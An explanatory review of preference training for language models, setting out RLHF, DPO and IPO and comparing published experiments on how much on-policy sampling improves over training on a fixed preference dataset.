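# Approximating the gains of on-policy training from one fixed preference dataset: methods and limits

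## What is a fixed preference dataset, and what does on-policy sampling add to it?

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and its developers have usually trained it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). For preference training, someone compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes responses like the better one more probable.

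Each comparison is a preference pair, made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). A preference dataset is a large collection of such pairs. It is fixed when the developer cannot get more judgements, so training can use only the prompts, responses and judgements already collected.

The model being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, which assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. An on-policy sample is a response generated by the current policy. Training usually works better with such samples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which methods that sample during training beat methods that train only on the stored pairs. How much of this advantage a fixed dataset can provide depends on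 what the sampling contributes, which is easiest to see in the standard training procedure.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r^*(x,y)$, and ties the chance of winning a comparison to the difference between two rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

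Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. The win rate depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The model cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). Swamy and colleagues concede that it is a poor assumption when a dataset pools many raters' judgments, but they still use it for most of their analysis.

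Nobody observes $r^*$. Developers estimate it with a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. They fit it by making the recorded verdicts as likely as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The policy then learns to earn high scores from the reward model without moving too far from where it started:

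$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

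This two-stage procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), the developer cannot simply differentiate the objective through the generated response, and so uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). At each step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the higher-scoring responses.

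This objective uses on-policy samples in two ways, neither of which requires new human judgments. The reward model scores the samples, and the KL penalty is estimated from them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes the second use. The KL divergence in the objective is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires samples from the policy. Responses from the reference model would only give the divergence in the opposite direction.

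### DPO: the same objective without sampling

Rafailov and colleagues developed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling. Its loss follows from the objective above in four steps.

1. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:
$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$
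where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one.

2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives
$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

3. $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the two $Z$ terms cancel.

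4. Putting the policy in training in the place of $\pi_r$, and again making the recorded verdicts as likely as possible, yields the loss:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$
where $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the log ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's.

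*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of step 1. For a single prompt, the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ maximizes the objective.

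DPO uses the policy as its own reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the implicit reward. It treats each stored pair as a classification problem.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −40 and the rejected response −38. After some training, the policy gives them −38 and −41. The log ratios are then +2 and −3, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the gap between the rewards is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.622 \approx 0.474$. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, the gap was zero and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The pair's weight in the gradient has also fallen, from 0.5 to $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.378$, because the implicit rewards now put the two responses in the right order.

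Suppose the policy had instead ended up at −41 and −44. The log ratios are −1 and −6, the gap is again 0.5, and the loss is again 0.474. Yet both responses have become less likely than at the start, the chosen one by a factor of about 2.7 and the rejected one by a factor of about 400. The lost probability has gone to other responses, and this pair's loss does not depend on which ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, saw the probability of the chosen responses fall during training in all their experiments, most clearly in those that used only stored pairs. Sampling from the policy is the direct way to find out which responses gained the lost probability.

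### Near-certain preferences and the IPO loss

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out another weakness, which appears when one response always beats another. The Bradley-Terry model can then fit the data only with an infinite reward gap, and the best policy under DPO gives the losing response zero probability, however large $\beta$ is. Real preferences are rarely this one-sided, but small samples of them often are. When people prefer a response 80% of the time, three independent judgments will all favour it about half the time, and a pair with only one judgment always looks unanimous. A separately fitted reward model suffers less because, in practice, it underfits such extreme cases and its scores stay finite.

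Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared distance to a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The constant $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$. In the example above, the difference between the log ratios is 5. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is also 5, so the IPO loss is zero and training on this pair stops, whereas DPO would keep increasing the difference. If the difference grows to 10, the DPO loss falls further, to 0.313, while the IPO loss rises to 25.

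Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry fit has a finite solution, but the proof assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. Song and colleagues show that the outcome also depends on coverage, which is how well the stored responses represent those of the policies that training might reach, and that DPO needs more coverage than RLHF does.

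### Two distinctions that are easy to merge

Whether training is on-policy is a separate matter from whether it is online, though "on-policy" and "online" are often used as synonyms, as are "off-policy" and "offline". *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines on-policy responses as those that come from the current policy, and off-policy responses as those that come from anywhere else. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training keeps generating new responses.

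Online training is usually on-policy, but not always. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes generating new responses while the model is still learning from earlier ones, so the training is online but uses slightly off-policy data. Iterative DPO is also an intermediate case. In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses, a model or a person picks the preferred and rejected ones, and DPO trains on the batch. The policy changes slightly as it trains on each batch, so *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) classes such methods as only partially online.

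On-policy training does not require a special loss function. Tang and colleagues used the same IPO loss and the same source of prompts in their offline and on-policy runs. The response pairs came from the dataset in the offline runs and from the current policy in the on-policy runs. However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports cases where training on the policy's own responses did not help.

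### Why the stored responses drift away

A stored response can be off-policy even before training begins. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that many datasets contain responses from other models, often stronger ones, so a policy trained on them learns about text it would hardly ever produce. When Rafailov and colleagues used public datasets and the model behind the responses was unavailable, they first fine-tuned their reference model on the chosen responses to reduce this mismatch.

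Even a dataset that the reference model generated itself becomes outdated during training, because the policy changes. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes compound. If training makes each token of a 200-token response about 5% less likely, a drop of 0.05 in log probability per token, the log probability of the whole response falls by 10, and the response becomes about 22,000 times rarer. The stored preference is still correct, but it compares responses that the policy now almost never produces. Users see only what the current policy produces. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) identifies this mismatch between training and deployment.

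### Why not just collect more?

Developers use fixed preference datasets mostly because judgements are expensive and slow to collect. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives these reasons for collecting preference data before training and not updating it, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) says it is usually infeasible to have people judge every response that a model generates in training.

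Sampling also takes compute and time, even when no person is involved. RLHF must repeatedly generate responses from the policy and score them with a reward model, which is often a large language model itself. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports that, on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, offline DPO took 0.92 hours and three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67 hours.

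Some preference data can't be collected again. Someone who downloads a public preference dataset gets the raters' judgments but has no access to the raters, and may not have access to the model that produced the responses either.

These obstacles do not all rule out the same things. A developer who cannot pay for judgements may have plenty of computing power for sampling, while one who is short of computing power may have to do without any new responses. It therefore helps to separate three levels of access:

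- (a) **The dataset alone.** The method sees the stored pairs and nothing else. It may reweight them, change the loss, or fit a reward model and use it to rescore the stored responses, but it generates no new ones. Plain DPO and offline IPO belong here.
- (b) **The dataset plus unlabelled samples.** The policy also generates responses, but nothing judges them. They can still show where the policy's probability now lies. Song and colleagues built a method of this kind, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and uses fresh samples only to estimate the KL penalty.
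- (c) **The dataset plus self-labelled samples.** A model fitted only to the fixed dataset judges the policy's new responses. RLHF in its usual form is at this level, and so is iterative DPO when its preference model has seen no other comparisons.

New labels are outside all three. A new label is a judgement that does not derive from the dataset, such as a person's verdict, a stronger model's opinion, or the result of a checker like a test suite for code. The distinction is not sharp, because a reward model starts from pretrained weights, and a larger one brings knowledge that the policy may lack. Swamy et al. and Zhang et al. rule out this extra knowledge in their controlled experiments by starting the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint.

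### Which on-policy training is the target?

"Matching on-policy training" can mean two different things, and claims about offline methods are hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

The more modest aim, the same-data target, is to match the results of on-policy training that uses a reward model fitted to the same fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues compared offline and on-policy training in this setting. They relabelled every pair in the dataset with a large "golden" preference model of 11 billion parameters, which stood in for human raters. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the on-policy runs, they fitted a smaller proxy preference model to those same pairs and used it to judge the policy's responses. The policy and proxy each had 770 million parameters. The on-policy runs still did better on all four datasets.

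This result is surprising because the extra steps cannot add any information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues argue this using the data processing inequality from information theory. Passing data through a reward model can lose information about the preferences but cannot add any, and sampling from the policy adds none either. So offline methods must fall short of the same-data target for some reason other than a lack of judgements. Methods at level (c) can reach this target almost by definition, since the target is itself a level (c) method. The difficulty is getting close with only the stored pairs, or with those pairs and unlabelled samples.

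The harder aim, the new-label target, is to match on-policy training that receives new labels along the way. The experiment by Tang and colleagues also includes a version of this target. They compared every other policy with one trained on-policy against the golden model itself, which they describe as having privileged information. A less obvious version occurs when the reward model has learned from a large outside collection of preferences. Zhang and colleagues separate such comparisons from those that start from equal data. They consider an on-policy win unsurprising when outside data is used, because the on-policy side had more to learn from.

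An offline method that falls short of the same-data target is failing to extract something that the dataset contains, and a better loss or more computing power might fix that. Reaching the new-label target requires some information that was never in the dataset. Tang and colleagues found that the proxy agreed with the golden model less and less often as the policy moved away from the stored responses. Labels from the golden model on the new responses would have corrected the proxy, but the proxy's own labels could not, because they came from the model that was losing accuracy.

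## How large is the on-policy advantage when both sides start from the same preference data?

In the controlled 2024 experiment by Tang and colleagues, on-policy training performed better on all four tasks, and most of the policies were small. One task was summarisation, with a dataset from OpenAI. Two were helpful and harmless dialogue, with datasets from Anthropic. The fourth used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots.

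The "golden" model that labelled the stored pairs also evaluated the trained policies. On 2,048 prompts, it compared each policy with the one trained against the golden model. The other on-policy runs were trained against only the proxy, which was fitted to the stored pairs.

All the policies started from a model fine-tuned on both the chosen and the rejected responses of all four datasets. The stored responses therefore resembled what the policy would write at the start of training. This setup is more favorable to offline training than the common one, in which a public dataset contains another model's responses.

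### What counts as a fair comparison?

Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model and did not try to equalise the computing power that the two sides used. On both sides, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. The fall is due to over-optimisation, in which training keeps improving the learned score while true quality drops.

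At a given distance, the on-policy runs generally had a higher win rate. Their peak win rate was also higher on every task, by a wide margin on summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues present these results as curves and do not give a single number for the gap.

The tuning favoured the offline side, which still fell short. The on-policy runs all used one setting (4,000 gradient steps, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a regularisation coefficient of 0.1), which came partly from earlier work with extensive tuning on the summarisation task. For the offline runs, Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the regularisation coefficient and the number of steps, up to 20,000, and pooled all the results, which gave the offline side many more chances to produce a good policy. The experiment doesn't show how the policies would do on new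 prompts, because every prompt came from the training data.

### Five possible explanations

**Coverage.** An on-policy run keeps generating responses, so it learns from far more varied text than the dataset contains. To test whether this variety explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved everything one on-policy run had produced, including the proxy's preference labels, and trained a fresh policy on it. They shuffled the data first, because in the original order the fresh policy would start from the same place, make the same updates and reproduce the original run. Although it saw the same pairs as the original run, the fresh policy did little better than ordinary offline training.

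Performance held steady under light shuffling but dropped sharply as the shuffling increased. Heavy shuffling breaks the match between each pair and the policy that learns from it, since early pairs can appear late in training and late pairs early. With this loss and model size, even a fixed dataset containing every response from a successful on-policy run would therefore not have been enough. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data came much closer to the on-policy result.

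**Response quality.** Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training did worse because the stored responses were too poor. They used the policies from the end of the on-policy runs, which had high win rates, to generate both responses of every pair, and the golden model labelled the new pairs. Offline training on them improved only slightly on the starting model, even with a tuned learning rate and 20,000 steps. This happened despite the golden model's labels on new responses, which gave the offline side information that the original dataset lacked. A likely reason is that the starting model would rarely have written such responses itself.

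Offline training turns the policy into a classifier of preference pairs, so the on-policy advantage might simply come from using a separate judge that classifies them better. Tang and colleagues found that the proxy judge was more accurate, getting 70% to 90% of its training pairs right, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline runs, accuracy had little to do with win rate. The on-policy policies wrote the best responses but classified the stored pairs correctly less than half the time. None of the policies could reliably tell which of two responses it had written was better.

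A loss that only improves classification of the stored pairs is therefore unlikely to close the gap. However, the comparison between the two kinds of classifier was not perfectly even, because the proxy evaluates both responses together, whereas an implicit reward scores each one separately. Tang and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a reward model that scores single responses.

The IPO loss compares the two responses in a pair and, like the DPO loss, can fall while both become less likely. Tang and colleagues replaced this contrastive loss with a best-of-2 loss, which raises the probability of the better response in each pair and does not use the other. On-policy training still did better on two of three tasks. On the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training matched on-policy training and did slightly better at larger distances from the starting model.

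The best-of-2 runs also weaken the case against coverage as an explanation for the on-policy advantage. When training only imitated the winning responses, offline training on the shuffled data performed about as well as the on-policy run. The order of the data mattered much more for IPO.

**Model size.** Tang and colleagues also trained policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, with the same proxy as judge. At each size, they compared each method's best results with the best on-policy result. The gap between ordinary offline and on-policy training shrank slowly as the policies grew, and the researchers could not tell whether it would level off. The gap between training on shuffled data and on-policy training shrank much faster on two of three tasks. Results were less clear on Chatbot Arena, where the offline and on-policy runs performed similarly at 3 billion parameters.

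The finding that coverage explains little may partly reflect the use of small models. The larger policies were also trained with a proxy judge that stayed the same size. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy to raise peak on-policy performance and widen the gap with offline training again.

### Which pairs helped offline training most?

Having found no single explanation that accounts for the gap, Tang and colleagues asked what kind of dataset offline training can use well. They kept the prompts, changed the source of the responses, and had the golden model label every pair. They tried these combinations:

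- one response from the starting model and one from the on-policy policy after 800 steps
- one from the on-policy policy after 800 steps and one from the same policy after 4,000 steps
- both from the policy after 4,000 steps

The pairs that included a response from the starting model worked best. Pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 also had a clear contrast between the two responses, but the contrast did not help much when both were far from what the starting model would write. The new datasets also did not clearly beat the original one. Both responses in an original pair resembled the starting model's output, and replacing one with a response from step 800 helped on only some tasks.

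Tang and colleagues reason that pairs sampled from the starting model are nearly on-policy at the beginning of training, so the policy can take at least one sound step before it drifts away from them. This suggests sampling from the starting model only once and labelling the results. The golden model did the labelling in this experiment, but a developer with only a fixed dataset would have to rely on a judge fitted to that dataset.

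### PPO against DPO

In practice, developers are more likely to choose between PPO and DPO than between two versions of IPO. PPO and DPO differ in their losses as well as in sampling. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also ran iterative DPO, with a learned reward model as the judge.

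An OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training scored each model's responses. The fine-tuned starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. By this measure, PPO improved on the starting model more than twice as much as DPO did. When GPT-4 compared PPO's responses with DPO's, PPO won 42% of the comparisons, lost 30% and tied the rest.

The difference looks small in another comparison from the same work. PPO won 57% of the time against the chosen responses in the dataset, while DPO and iterative DPO each won 55%, even though iterative DPO had closed more than half of the reward-score gap between DPO and PPO.

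PPO has a reputation for being hard to tune, and Xu and colleagues found three adjustments that help: normalising the reward signal within training, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy. On HH-RLHF these raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and PPO was already well ahead of DPO without them. They helped far more on programming tasks.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments on their second dialogue dataset, SafeRLHF, much of the gap depended on how the offline run was prepared. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised its rate to 71.8%. Then removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. Together, these changes reduced the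 gap from 44 percentage points to less than 4 without new samples.

The last step, removing the pairs with two safe responses, lowered DPO's helpfulness score from +2.46 to −2.86, measured relative to Beaver, a published model used as the baseline. Iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 99.9% after four rounds, but its helpfulness score was −2.96. PPO, starting from the model fine-tuned on safe responses, reached a safety rate of 99.6% and a helpfulness score of +4.47. On this dataset, PPO's lasting advantage was that it did not have to trade helpfulness for safety.

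### A smaller gap on standard benchmarks

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller advantage. They trained Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on five preference datasets. DPO learned from each dataset directly. PPO generated new responses to the same prompts, and a reward model fitted to the same pairs scored them. They tested the models on eleven benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table gives the average score over these six categories, and PPO's lead or deficit in three of them.

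| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO has a higher average score than DPO on every dataset, but its overall advantage is only 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues report an average safety gain of 2.3 points for PPO, nearly all of it from Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe. PPO was worse on truthfulness for four of the five datasets. Coding is the only one of these three categories where PPO led on every dataset.

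On HH-RLHF the difference is 0.1 points, although Xu and colleagues had found PPO clearly ahead on the same dataset. The two teams used different models and measured different things. Preference training on these datasets hardly changes a model's factual knowledge, so an average that includes tests of that knowledge will understate differences in conversation quality. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges open-ended answers, Ivison and colleagues found PPO ahead by 3.4 points on average.

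*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 review, misreports these results by crediting Ivison and colleagues with showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. DPO did best on UltraFeedback, but PPO still led there by 1.2 points, as large a lead as on any of the five datasets. The data did matter more than the algorithm, as the review says, since changing from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback added 6.3 points with DPO alone.

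### A 2026 comparison, with and without noisy labels

Zhang and colleagues repeated the controlled design in 2026, with DPO in place of IPO. A reward model based on Mistral-7B labelled pairs from HH-RLHF and evaluated the final responses. The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, released in 2023. In each of three rounds of iterative DPO, the policy generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and a separate reward model fitted to the stored pairs selected the best and worst responses for training.

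Iterative DPO outperformed offline DPO at both model sizes. For the larger model, its win rate averaged 72.7% across two opponents, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. Against the starting model, iterative DPO won 84.3% of comparisons and offline DPO won 78.6%, a difference of about 6 points. Against the dataset's chosen responses, which were harder to beat, iterative DPO won 61.1% and offline DPO won 47.9%, a difference of about 13 points.

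Iterative DPO averaged 41.2% after its first round and 61.8% after its second, and overtook offline DPO only in the third. Stopping after two rounds would have produced a slightly worse model than offline DPO, despite the extra sampling.

Noise in the labels can reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the recorded preferences. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, which leaves the labels only slightly better than random, offline DPO averaged 37.6% and iterative DPO 11.3%. The iterative policy lost to its starting model in most comparisons, and its win rate fell with every round. The reward model had been trained on bad labels, and each round treated the labels it gave new responses as certain.

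RDPO, an offline variant of DPO that allows for flipped labels, beat plain DPO when labels were noisy. At the 30% noise level, it averaged 55.0%, slightly more than iterative DPO. On clean data, it did worse than plain DPO. The measured on-policy advantage therefore depends on whether the offline method suits the data, and comparing against a single offline baseline can exaggerate it.

This also matters for the experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which a golden model labelled every pair. Its labels are more consistent than labels from many human raters would be, and a judge fitted to consistent preferences is more useful for on-policy training.

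All these same-data comparisons used policies with 770 million to 13 billion parameters. When the labels are reasonably clean, on-policy training does better fairly consistently, but the size of its advantage varies. Tang and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed slowly in larger models, so it is risky to apply any of these figures to models many times bigger.

### Published gaps that include new labels

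Many reported gaps come from comparisons in which the two sides used different data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that online versions of DPO often need a judge, either a person or a reward model, throughout training. Whether the comparison is equal then depends on what data the judge learned from. Zhang and colleagues classify the iterative-DPO results of Xiong and colleagues (2024) and Tajwar and colleagues (2024) as cases where the judge had learned from a large outside dataset.

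The most dramatic result from Xu and colleagues also comes from a comparison in which PPO received new labels. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the test problems when trained with PPO and none when trained with DPO. DPO used stored correct and incorrect programs, while PPO training ran test cases on every program the model wrote, which produced new labels.

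However, new labels do not explain the whole difference on that task. Iterative DPO also used labels from the test cases, yet it solved only 3.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the model before either kind of training. The choice of algorithm evidently mattered too, so not every lead of PPO over DPO should be treated as a measure of what on-policy sampling contributes.

Additional preference data do not always increase the on-policy advantage either. When Ivison and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of datasets instead of UltraFeedback alone, the policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and from 62.8 to 61.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Using the larger reward model with the same UltraFeedback pairs did help in one area, raising accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%. The larger reward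 model had more knowledge from pretraining than the 13-billion-parameter policy.

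## If sampling adds no information about preferences, where does the advantage come from?

On-policy training usually won the same-data comparisons, which Swamy and colleagues find odd because of the data processing inequality. This theorem applies to chains in which each step depends only on the one before. Here people's preferences $P$ determine the verdicts in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the dataset determines the reward model $r$. The inequality is then

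$$I(P;\,r) \le I(P;\,\mathcal{D})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much an observer can learn about one quantity from the other.

Suppose the dataset contains a single pair, in which a rater chose the shorter of two summaries. A reward model fitted to this pair might favour short summaries in general. It could then label a thousand new pairs, but those labels would contain no more evidence about the rater's preferences than the original choice.

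The policy's own samples add no evidence about preferences either, because they depend only on its parameters, the prompts and chance. Swamy and colleagues point out that, once a reward model exists, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling, by working backwards from every complete response to its first token. There are far too many possible responses to do this in practice, so sampling is a way to save computation.

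### When the two methods must agree

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, on-policy sampling brings no benefit. Their proof compares two kinds of reward model. A global reward model takes the whole response and outputs one number. A local reward model is a policy that scores a response by summing the log probabilities it assigns to each token. DPO's implicit reward is a local reward model with the reference model's log probabilities subtracted.

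Their first equivalence result, Theorem 2.2, rests on these assumptions:

- **The same functions are available to both sides.** Every scoring rule that the reward model can express is also the log probability of some policy that the developer could train, and the reverse.
- **Optimisation is exact.** Each stage finds the true optimum, and both sides fit the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
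- **There is no reference model.** The second stage of RLHF rewards the policy for its entropy (how widely it spreads its probability) and applies no KL penalty.

RLHF then returns the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the pairs. The theorem holds regardless of the number of pairs or their coverage.

The proof has two steps. Both methods start by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, and the fitted reward $\hat r(x,y)$ equals $\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the directly fitted policy. RLHF then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected reward plus entropy. Substituting the fitted reward gives

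$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

which is largest when $\pi = \hat\pi$. The second stage just recovers the policy that direct fitting had already found.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and raters prefer A to B two-thirds of the time and B to C two-thirds of the time. The fitted reward then drops by $\log 2$ from A to B and again from B to C. RLHF gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Direct fitting solves $\sigma(\log\pi(A) - \log\pi(B)) = 2/3$ and the same equation for B and C. This also makes A twice as likely as B and B twice as likely as C, so the probabilities are the same.

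Theorem 2.3 restores the reference model and the KL penalty, and shows that RLHF and DPO agree. It also assumes that the developer could train two particular policies: the best of all possible policies for the DPO loss, and the best for the same loss without a reference model. The DPO solution combines the fitted preferences with the reference model, and a network that can represent each separately may be unable to represent the combination.

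The theorems also don't guarantee that the two methods reach the same solution when many fit the data equally well. The methods then share a set of optimal solutions, as the later version by Swamy and colleagues makes explicit, but two real training runs can end at different members of that set. A fixed dataset allows many such solutions because its pairs do little to constrain the scores of responses it does not contain.

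### A controlled test on summarisation

Swamy and colleagues then tried to match these conditions as closely as they could in practice. They trained Pythia models on about 93,000 preference pairs from OpenAI's summarisation data. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same pairs.

For the on-policy runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Training on these pairs used the same DPO loss and hyperparameters as the offline runs. Swamy and colleagues call this online DPO, but they drew all the samples in one batch before training, so it amounts to one round of iterative DPO. They also tuned offline DPO carefully, and it scored well above the results in earlier work.

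GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with summaries written by people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the stored pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes over the stored pairs | 52.2 | not reported |
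| On-policy round, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| On-policy round, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same fine-tuned starting model and the same number of gradient steps, the on-policy round beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes. Longer training does not explain this. For the smaller model, a second pass over the stored pairs added 2.5 points to the DPO result, while an on-policy round added 9.6. GPT-4o's preferences do not seem to explain it either, since on-policy training also scored better on a measure that combined fit to the preference data with KL divergence from the reference model.

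### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues reject

After ruling out other explanations, Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain the mechanism, since neither the samples nor their labels add information about preferences.

Another explanation is that offline methods are poor at keeping the policy near the reference model, as the coverage results of Song and colleagues suggest. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. They also note that their own online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss constrains the policy only on the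 responses in its training pairs. It probably gives better control when the policy wrote those responses itself.

Redundant examples might also make the optimisation easier, much as extra digits make a sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues generated and labelled summaries for additional posts, nearly tripling the on-policy training set, but the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against a general benefit from more data, though the experiment added more prompts rather than more responses to each prompt.

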